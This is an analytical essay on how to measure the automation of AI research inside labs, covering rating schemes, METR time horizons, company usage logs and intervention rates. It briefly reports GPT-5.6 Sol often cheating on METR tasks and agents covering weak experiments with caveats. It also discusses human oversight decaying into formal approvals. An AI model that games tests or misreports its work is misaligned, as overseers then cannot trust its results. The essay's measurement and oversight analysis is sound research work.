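Epoch AI's rubric uses one rating for both how much work AI does and how much control people keep. As the rating rises, AI goes from doing parts of a task to doing all of it, and people go from reviewing everything to doing almost nothing. But the two don't always change together. Suppose an agent writes nearly all of a training program and an engineer reads every line. This looks like a 4 by the amount of work AI does but a 2 by the engineer's role. A small script that deletes old files from a cluster without asking anyone does very little of the work of running the cluster, but nobody reviews what it does.

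The same ambiguity affects published figures. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means what it does in Epoch AI's rubric, people still correct and approve that work, but many readers would take the word to mean that Claude decides what Anthropic studies.

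Anthropic found from usage data that in a typical session with Claude, people hand over the work but still make most of the decisions about what to do. Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

A measurement of the decide phase needs to separate generating options from selecting one, as Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scheme does. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The sample covered only academics, from seven fields, so the results don't show how AI companies divide the work.

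Scoring the four functions separately avoids most of the ambiguity. According to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), software researchers have already used the four functions to describe AI support for programmers, in a framework called AI-SEAL.

### Two tasks scored by function

The hypothetical scores below rate each function of two research tasks on the 0 to 5 scale. The first task, monitoring a training run, appears twice because two teams could automate it differently.

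| Task | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor a training run, with an agent on watch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitor a training run, with automatic restarts | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Choose which method to scale up | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, an agent monitors the model's error rate and the hardware. When the error rate jumps, the agent works out a likely cause, which an engineer checks. The engineer then decides whether to continue, return to an earlier saved copy of the model or stop, and does most of the restart by hand. High scores for the first two functions are plausible today. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks.

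The team in the second row has only a simple rule that restarts the run from the last saved copy whenever the error rate passes a limit. The engineers find out in the morning and read the logs to learn why. If a faulty batch of data caused the error rate to jump, the run may have hit the same batch and restarted many times overnight.

Both arrangements average 3, but the engineer makes the decision in the first and investigates it afterwards in the second. The first team therefore needs a safeguard against the engineer believing a wrong diagnosis, while the second needs a limit on the number of restarts or an alarm that wakes somebody up.

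In the third row, agents collect the results of small experiments and forecast how well each method would work in a much larger model. The head of research chooses the method, and agents do much of the work of reserving the computing time. The profile is close to the first row's, and a person decides in both. But restarting a run by mistake might waste a day, while scaling up the wrong method could waste months of computing. Levels of automation don't show such differences, so a measurement should record how serious an error would be alongside the scores.

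The third row's score of 1 for choosing also depends on the head of research actually weighing the options. If the head of research accepts 49 of the agents' 50 recommendations, a 1 is too low. Raters must also agree on where a task ends. For example, launching the large training run belongs to the run phase, so counting it here too would score the same work twice.

A count, such as the share of tasks in which a person chooses the action, is a better single figure than the average level.

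### The handoff test

Scores for single tasks don't show partial closure, because it depends partly on how work moves between tasks. A simple test is to count how many consecutive stages a piece of work passes through with no human decision.

For each piece of work, raters mark every point where a person chose, changed, approved or rejected something before the work continued. The score is the largest number of complete phases between two consecutive points.

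The agent's overnight work on the sparse-attention project scores 2 if a researcher reads the raw results in the morning, because the agent has completed two stages, build and run. If other agents analyse the results and write the report before anyone looks, the score is 4. If an agent then uses the report to pick and design the next experiment, the score reaches 6, completing the loop. If a person approves each handoff, the score is only 1, however much of the work AI does.

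For this test, a decision should count as human only if a person saw the work and could have changed what happened next. Silence during a period when someone could have objected doesn't count, and neither does approval by another AI. AI approval is excluded because the "user" in the scheme of Feng and colleagues can be an AI agent, so an agent with an approver may have no person overseeing it.

Feng and colleagues also warn that people who lose interest may approve actions carelessly. A team can check logs for whether a reviewer opened the work, how long they kept it open, and how often they refused approval. The team could then calculate the score twice, once counting every approval as a decision and once counting only those where the reviewer opened the work. If the score goes from 2 to 5, many of the approvals are a formality.

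A high handoff score can still be trivial. Engineers have long used programs that try out hundreds of settings for a training run, measure each result and pick the next settings to try. Such a program repeats part of the loop many times without a person. People supply the range of settings and the metric to maximize, which is level 2 on Takahashi's scale. A report of the handoff score should therefore include what people fixed in advance and how much computing the unattended work used.

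The test also doesn't show whether the unattended work was good. The AI Scientist can go from an idea to a draft paper in one automated process, so it would score about 5, but *AutoResearch AI* places it at level 2 because people still have to verify the output. That survey states that it does not base its levels on the length of the process alone.

A more demanding definition of automation is based on what would happen without people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is fairly arbitrary. A much earlier milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, comes when machines can make any progress at all without people.

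Cotra's definition is about whether people are still needed, which the handoff test can't measure. A laboratory may let agents work alone for weeks and still depend on its researchers for every good idea. No company will fire its researchers to find out whether it still needs them, so any answer is an estimate. But a company can calculate a handoff score from its own logs every month.

### Making the ratings reliable

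Raters need written anchors that describe what they would see at each level, because two people who rate the same task should arrive at the same level. For choosing an action while monitoring a run, the level 4 anchor might be "the agent proposes a restart and waits for an engineer to approve it", and the level 5 anchor might be "the agent restarts the run without asking".

Some cases will still fall between two anchors. *AutoResearch AI* assigns each system to the lowest level that fits what it has demonstrated. This rule guards against inflated claims but makes the ratings a little too low. Raters should apply it in every period or in none, because a change in the rule will look like a change in automation.

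At least two people should rate each task independently before discussing it. The raters should include people who do the task regularly and people who have no stake in the result. Asking staff for general impressions is not enough. METR judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the framing and how fine-grained the questions were. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated.

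The raters' agreement is easy to overstate, because two people can often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of tasks on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each judge whether a person approved the action before it began in 60 tasks, and each answers yes for 48. They agree on 42 yeses and 6 noes, or 80% of the tasks. If each had said yes to a random 80% of the tasks, they would have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Agreement this weak is a good reason to rewrite the anchors before publishing.

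Statisticians often measure agreement between raters on a 0 to 5 scale with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts for less than one between 0 and 5. The usual weights treat the steps between levels as equal, which they may not be, so calculating kappa for yes-or-no questions is safer. The O*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* includes a reliability test in its proposed plan for evaluating indices of AI's effect on jobs.

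### Weights and new tasks

The share of tasks that AI has automated depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI divides tasks that call for taste more finely, which probably lowers the share by adding entries that are hard to automate. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, which sorts tasks from many occupations, has 1,732 task statements under analysis and 992 under design, but notes that these counts are not labour-market weights. The higher count for analysis doesn't necessarily mean that people spend more time on it.

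Tasks can be weighted by hours of work, but this undervalues short, important tasks such as choosing a research direction. To estimate the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, Anthropic's Economic Index report weighted tasks by their importance within the job and by Claude's success rate on them. A laboratory could publish one set of results weighted by hours and another weighted by importance, so that readers could see whether the choice matters.

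Whatever the weights are, they should stay fixed for some time. If they are updated to the hours people now spend, a task counts less the more time AI saves on it. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a month on coding and 50 on choosing experiments. Agents then take over the coding, and people spend only 5 hours a month on it. By the original hours, AI has automated half of the work, but with updated weights the automated share appears to be 9%, because coding makes up only 5 of the 55 hours.

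Tasks that disappear cause a similar distortion. If AI leads four of ten equally weighted tasks, its share is 40%. If two of those four become unnecessary, the share falls to two out of eight, or 25%. Even if people take over none of AI's remaining tasks, the share falls to 20% when they take on two new ones, such as reviewing agents' logs and settling conflicts between agents.

A rule made in advance can keep changes in the task list from distorting the measure. Raters could keep a vanished task at its old weight in a separate category, so readers can see how much of the original work no longer exists. They could add new tasks only at scheduled revisions, and score both the old and new lists for one period so the two series can be linked. Statistical agencies do something similar with price indexes when a product is no longer sold.

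## Tests of what AI can do at each research stage

The Epoch AI authors hoped that benchmarks could replace some of their subjective ratings. A benchmark, or capability test, gives an AI system a set task under controlled conditions and scores the result. Researchers have written many benchmarks for the build and run phases, where a program can often check the answer, but very few for the decide phase, where it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. In one early benchmark, *RE-Bench* by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours.

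### Time horizons

METR's time horizon mostly covers the build phase, with some running of experiments. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

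To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff check the runs for reward hacking and fit a curve in which the chance of success, *p*, falls as tasks get longer:

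*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. METR also reports a horizon at 80% success. If *k* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of under seven hours.

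The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that could tell in advance which kind of task it had would get much more reliable work from the same model.

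METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Horizons were then doubling every seven months. By 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it added much longer tasks. In the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

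### How firm the horizon figures are

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exactly known, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no person finished. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

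The lengths of the new tasks may be even less certain, because METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its better professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

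Making a task ten times longer also does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Above that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This affects how to read the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part, because the best models had already passed thirty minutes by March 2025.

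Scoring rules can matter more than any of this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lower figure is the useful one because a laboratory can't use work that only appears to be finished, though a laboratory that accepted whatever passed its automatic checks might accept such work anyway. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

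### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. For comparison, Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

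Because the task stays the same, the test tracks change from one model to the next well, but it is a poor measure of research speed. The figure of 52 is the speedup of the code, which now does in one minute what used to take 52. The human figure of 4 is for a few hours of work, and a person with a month might get much further, so the two figures don't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person. The possible gain also depends on how slow the code was at the start. Engineers have already worked hard to improve the code that trains a company's largest models, so an agent would probably find less to improve there.

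The test shows that a model can work through many short cycles of building something, running it and reading the result without help, if somebody has chosen the goal and a program can measure progress towards it.

### Designing experiments with a score to aim for

Another Anthropic project, from April 2026, gave agents more freedom. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and chose what to try next.

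Anthropic scored the work by how much of a performance gap it closed. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling accuracy in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would raise accuracy to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would raise it to 79.4%.

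This is evidence that agents can design useful experiments, but the comparison favoured them. The agents worked 800 hours in total, ten times as much as two people who each work a forty-hour week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The poor transfer matters most for the analyse phase. Agents that can check a score see at once whether an idea raises it, but they don't have to judge whether the score still measures what they want it to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the project with automatically scored tests, despite the project's length.

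The size of the win also depends on the human competition. Two people with a week set a lower standard than a method that a team refined for a year. A claim that AI beats human researchers therefore needs to specify which researchers and how long they had.

### Research questions without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research whose answers no program can check. One existing approach is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three such papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance depends heavily on chance. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many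 cheaply generated papers and report only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. For each, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra credit for computing, and free access to the web.

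The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave both papers a clear rejection, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored best, at 3 and 2 out of 4. Quality scored 2 and 1, because the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Clarity scored 1 and 2, because dense writing made it hard to tell what mattered. Both papers also broke the conference's format rules, although the agents had strict instructions on length.

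The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. They found no effect and reported this as a finding. Small experiments often miss real effects, so both the design and the analysis were flawed. One of Owen's interviewees had feared this kind of mistake, which could lead a researcher to abandon a good method.

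The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewers' complaints matched what the human graders later wrote. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Each stopped with hours left and more than half of the model credit unspent. AI was therefore fairly good at finding faults in the research but bad at deciding what to do about them, and a single score for the analyse phase would hide that difference.

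Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the cause was probably not one model or one badly designed tool. These results are from mid-2026 and may not hold for the stronger models released since.

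### Choosing the next step

Deciding is the hardest phase to test, and the available tests cover only small parts of it. Anthropic tested one of the smallest, choosing the next step in the middle of an investigation. Its staff picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a direction that led the session off course for a time. The staff showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

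A win rate of 64% does not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because of how the moments were chosen. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose badly 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone selects only moments at which the researcher chose badly, the model will still choose well at 80% of them and win about 80% of the comparisons. A model that chose badly 36% of the time, nearly twice as often as the researcher, would win 64%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because some moments are difficult for everyone, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses the human choice as a yardstick for comparing models.

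The test is better suited to comparing models. Each model faced the same kind of hard moment, so the rise from 51% to 64% probably reflects some real improvement. The size of the improvement is unclear because, with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Claude, as the judge, may also rate suggestions more highly when they resemble its own. It had information about what went wrong with the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which could have revealed flaws in it too.

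METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment on a larger scale. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal also reports both results and describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use. Both results can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be competent but measure something METR doesn't need to know. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

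The improvement on evaluation design matters more than the lack of a usable result, because it suggests that judgment is improving along with coding. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind and no unit like human hours for measuring them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for judgment. Designing one evaluation on request is also much easier to test than choosing which of ten research programmes should get a company's computing power.

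### From a test score to a level of automation

Test scores set an upper limit on how far a laboratory could automate a stage and still get acceptable work. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, much of the build and run phases could reach 4, judging by these results, because agents can complete long tasks from a request but fail often enough that people have to correct and approve their work. Short tasks with thorough automatic checks could reach 5. Designing and analysing might reach 4 where the work can be scored reliably, but hardly more than 2 or 3 on open questions like those in the shadow evaluations. For the decide phase, the evidence supports little more than using AI to suggest options.

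These limits are approximate and can change quickly. Better tools or a larger budget may bring out abilities that a test missed, and companies have stronger models than the public ones that METR tests. The limits also apply only to work done well, since a laboratory can hand a stage to an agent that does it badly.

How much a laboratory should automate below the limit depends heavily on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, an agent completes it with probability *p*, and a person needs *c* hours to find out whether the agent succeeded. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task by hand, delegating it costs an average of

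*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

hours of human time. That is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*.

If an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person 27 hours, delegating the task saves time only when checking the result takes less than 13.5 hours. If automatic tests and a quick reading are enough to check it in one hour, delegation takes 14.5 hours on average and saves almost half of the work. If someone has to spend 15 hours going through the data and repeating an experiment, delegation takes 28.5 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. A team can therefore have good reason to automate much of its coding but none of an analysis that is hard to verify, even if the agent scores the same on both. If the team skips the check, the task is fully automated, but the result is wrong half the time.

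Ordinary work also differs from test tasks in ways that lower performance. METR's tasks suit someone new to a project because the instructions contain everything needed, while much of a researcher's work depends on earlier conversations and a familiar code base. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though they included the top two models on its own index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR's horizon from a separate index of capabilities.

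Even a perfect test of what AI can do would not show what level of automation is in use, because people decide how much of the work to hand over, as they do with the collision warning on airliners. Only records of who approved each change can show the level in use.

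## Usage records from inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own logs, which cover real research instead of test tasks. Most of the figures measure how much agents produce, and only a few concern who made or checked the decisions.

### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the organization's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

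An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, and many run at the same time. A researcher who runs four agents at once for six hours uses 24 agent-hours.

Agents supply 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, but their share of the work could be more or less than three quarters, because the amount of work done in an hour of running time varies. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same tasks in half the time, agents' 3.1 workdays would drop to about 1.6, although they would be doing just as much of the research. The figure would rise if researchers began giving each problem to three agents and keeping the best answer. It also doesn't measure how much control people have over the agents, because running time counts the same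 whether an agent asks for approval at every step or works unwatched.

OpenAI's spending figures show that agent use varies widely among its researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. An organization-wide average therefore describes few of the people included in it. OpenAI also counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

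OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose over the same period, but so did the company's computing power, and either could explain the increase.

### What OpenAI's agents work on

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, by Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

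The growth in monitoring is useful evidence that agents have spread from the build phase into the run phase. The small share for planning is weaker evidence that people still make the decisions, because a decision takes few words. Suppose an agent writes a 700-token recommendation to scale up sparse attention, the team accepts it, and agents then write 700,000 tokens of code. Planning makes up only 0.1% of the tokens, even though the recommendation determined what the agents built. The share would be the same if the team had rejected the recommendation and had the agents write that much code for something else. OpenAI's direct statement that its staff make these decisions is better evidence.

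One of OpenAI's records tracks how often researchers ask other people for help, so it doesn't depend on agent output. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support from other teams, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that hold office hours for troubleshooting experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

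Researchers are probably asking agents instead. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that its staff used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase, which are the kinds of things people ask about in a help channel. The decline is good evidence that agents have replaced some human help, because it measures something people stopped doing. However, it doesn't show the level of automation, because an agent that explains an error message and one that repairs the cluster by itself both save the researcher from posting a question.

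### Code at Anthropic and Google

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

The percentage of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reaches the main codebase. If Claude writes 800 of 1,000 merged lines and all of another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, it has written 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. The same ambiguity caused confusion earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this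 was true of only a minority of teams and that the average for merged code was about 50%.

Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For every 100 lines merged per engineer in 2024, that is 800 lines in 2026, of which Claude wrote at least 640. The remaining lines, up to 160, could be more than an engineer's whole output in 2024, even though one Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Much of this remainder probably wasn't typed by anyone. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps.

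Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to make them. Fixes like these raise Claude's share of the code without replacing any work that people had been doing. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

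The comparable figure for Google is 50% of new code, which Chan and colleagues take from an earnings call by Alphabet, Google's parent company, about the last quarter of 2025. This figure is older than Anthropic's, and because it covers all of Google, it doesn't measure research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

The share of code written by AI would be a better measure of automation if the company also reported who approved the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If an engineer must also approve each change, merging is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. If Claude's approval is enough, merging is at level 7 or higher, even if Claude wrote the same share of the code.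 Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, so people evidently still read much of the code. The share of changes merged without a human reading them would show how much people skip.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates computing power. Its main result, the one Campbell reported, was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. This figure and the code figure cover different months and use different units, but a company where AI writes more than four fifths of the merged code and leads about a quarter of the research has automated writing code far more than directing research.

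### Success with and without help

Both companies also measure whether agents complete the tasks that staff give them. OpenAI had an AI agent classify work sessions from January to July 2026 by outcome and by how long the work would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose across several task lengths, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once.

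OpenAI's success rates leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could make a large difference. If 100 sessions included 50 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 30 uncertain outcomes, the published success rate would be 71%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in analysis and planning than in coding, where a program often either works or doesn't, so the success rates are better evidence about the build and run phases.

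Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success, in which a separate Claude model counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

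The two companies' success rates can't be compared directly. Suppose OpenAI's agents succeeded at 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Since more than half of those successes needed an intervention, fewer than 30% of the tasks would count as successes under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic's rule is better for measuring automation, because it counts only work the agent finished without correction.

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, which also covers how researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with labour costs. According to Udinmwen, agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They do well at checking training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The build phase is therefore not always more automated than the run phase, and a single success rate for "coding" would hide the difference.

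### What an intervention shows

The intervention rate is the share of agent work sessions in which a person had to correct or redirect the agent or take over. Of the measures the companies publish, it comes closest to the levels of automation used in human factors, because it records what a person did about the machine's choices. But it doesn't fully determine the level. A session with a correction is at most level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, since someone was supervising. If there was no correction, the session could be at level 2, with an engineer reading and approving every step, or at level 5, with nobody checking the work.

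The timing of an intervention would help place the agent's action on the 1978 scale. A refused request for permission puts the action at level 5, a veto of an announced action at level 6, and a reversal after the engineer reads a report at level 7. The logs would also need to record the reason for each intervention, because researchers sometimes redirect an agent that has made no mistake when they change their minds.

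Longer tasks also give people more chances to intervene. If every hour of work had the same 11% chance of needing an intervention, people would intervene in 11% of one-hour tasks but about half of six-hour tasks (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). OpenAI's researchers have given agents longer tasks over time, which could raise the overall intervention rate even as the agents improve. OpenAI reports the rate separately by task length, which largely avoids this problem.

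### Two reasons for a falling rate

Anthropic says the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex and open-ended tasks. It treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, but the rate can also fall because people miss more of Claude's mistakes.

If interventions happen only when something is wrong, then

intervention rate = *e* × *d*,

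where *e* is the share of sessions with a serious error and *d* is the share of those errors that a person detects and acts on. The table follows a hypothetical laboratory through two different changes.

| Per 100 sessions | Serious errors | Share detected | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| After agents improve | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| After people pay less attention | 40 | 45% | 18 | 22 |

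Both changes cut the intervention rate in half, so a manager watching only that rate would see the same progress in both cases. But the laboratory misses half as many errors as before when the agents improve, and more than five times as many when people pay less attention.

Anthropic's success rate only partly resolves this. The Claude model that grades each session might flag an error that the engineer missed, but it might also miss the same plausible mistake, particularly if it tends to make such mistakes itself. The session would then count as a success.

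At Anthropic, part of the explanation is very likely that agents got better at everyday work, since Claude's scores on fixed tests rose sharply over the same year. People may also be paying less attention. Each engineer merges far more code than before, and reviewers are struggling to keep up. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is only one remark, and the volume of code is stronger evidence. Both causes probably contribute, but the published figures don't show how much each one does.

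### Data that would separate them

The most direct test would be to audit sessions in which nobody intervened. In the hypothetical laboratory, 82 of every 100 sessions pass without an intervention, whether the agents have improved or people have become less attentive. A serious error occurs in 2 of those 82 sessions in the first case and in 22 in the second. In a random sample of 200 such sessions, an auditor would therefore expect to find about 5 faulty ones if the agents had improved and about 54 if people had become less attentive. Even a small audit could distinguish the two cases, as long as the auditor had time to rerun the work and did not rely on the agent's own summary.

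The audit also gives an estimate of both unknown quantities. If *i* is the intervention rate and *u* is the share of untouched sessions that turn out to be faulty, then

*e* = *i* + *u*(1 − *i*) and *d* = *i*/*e*.

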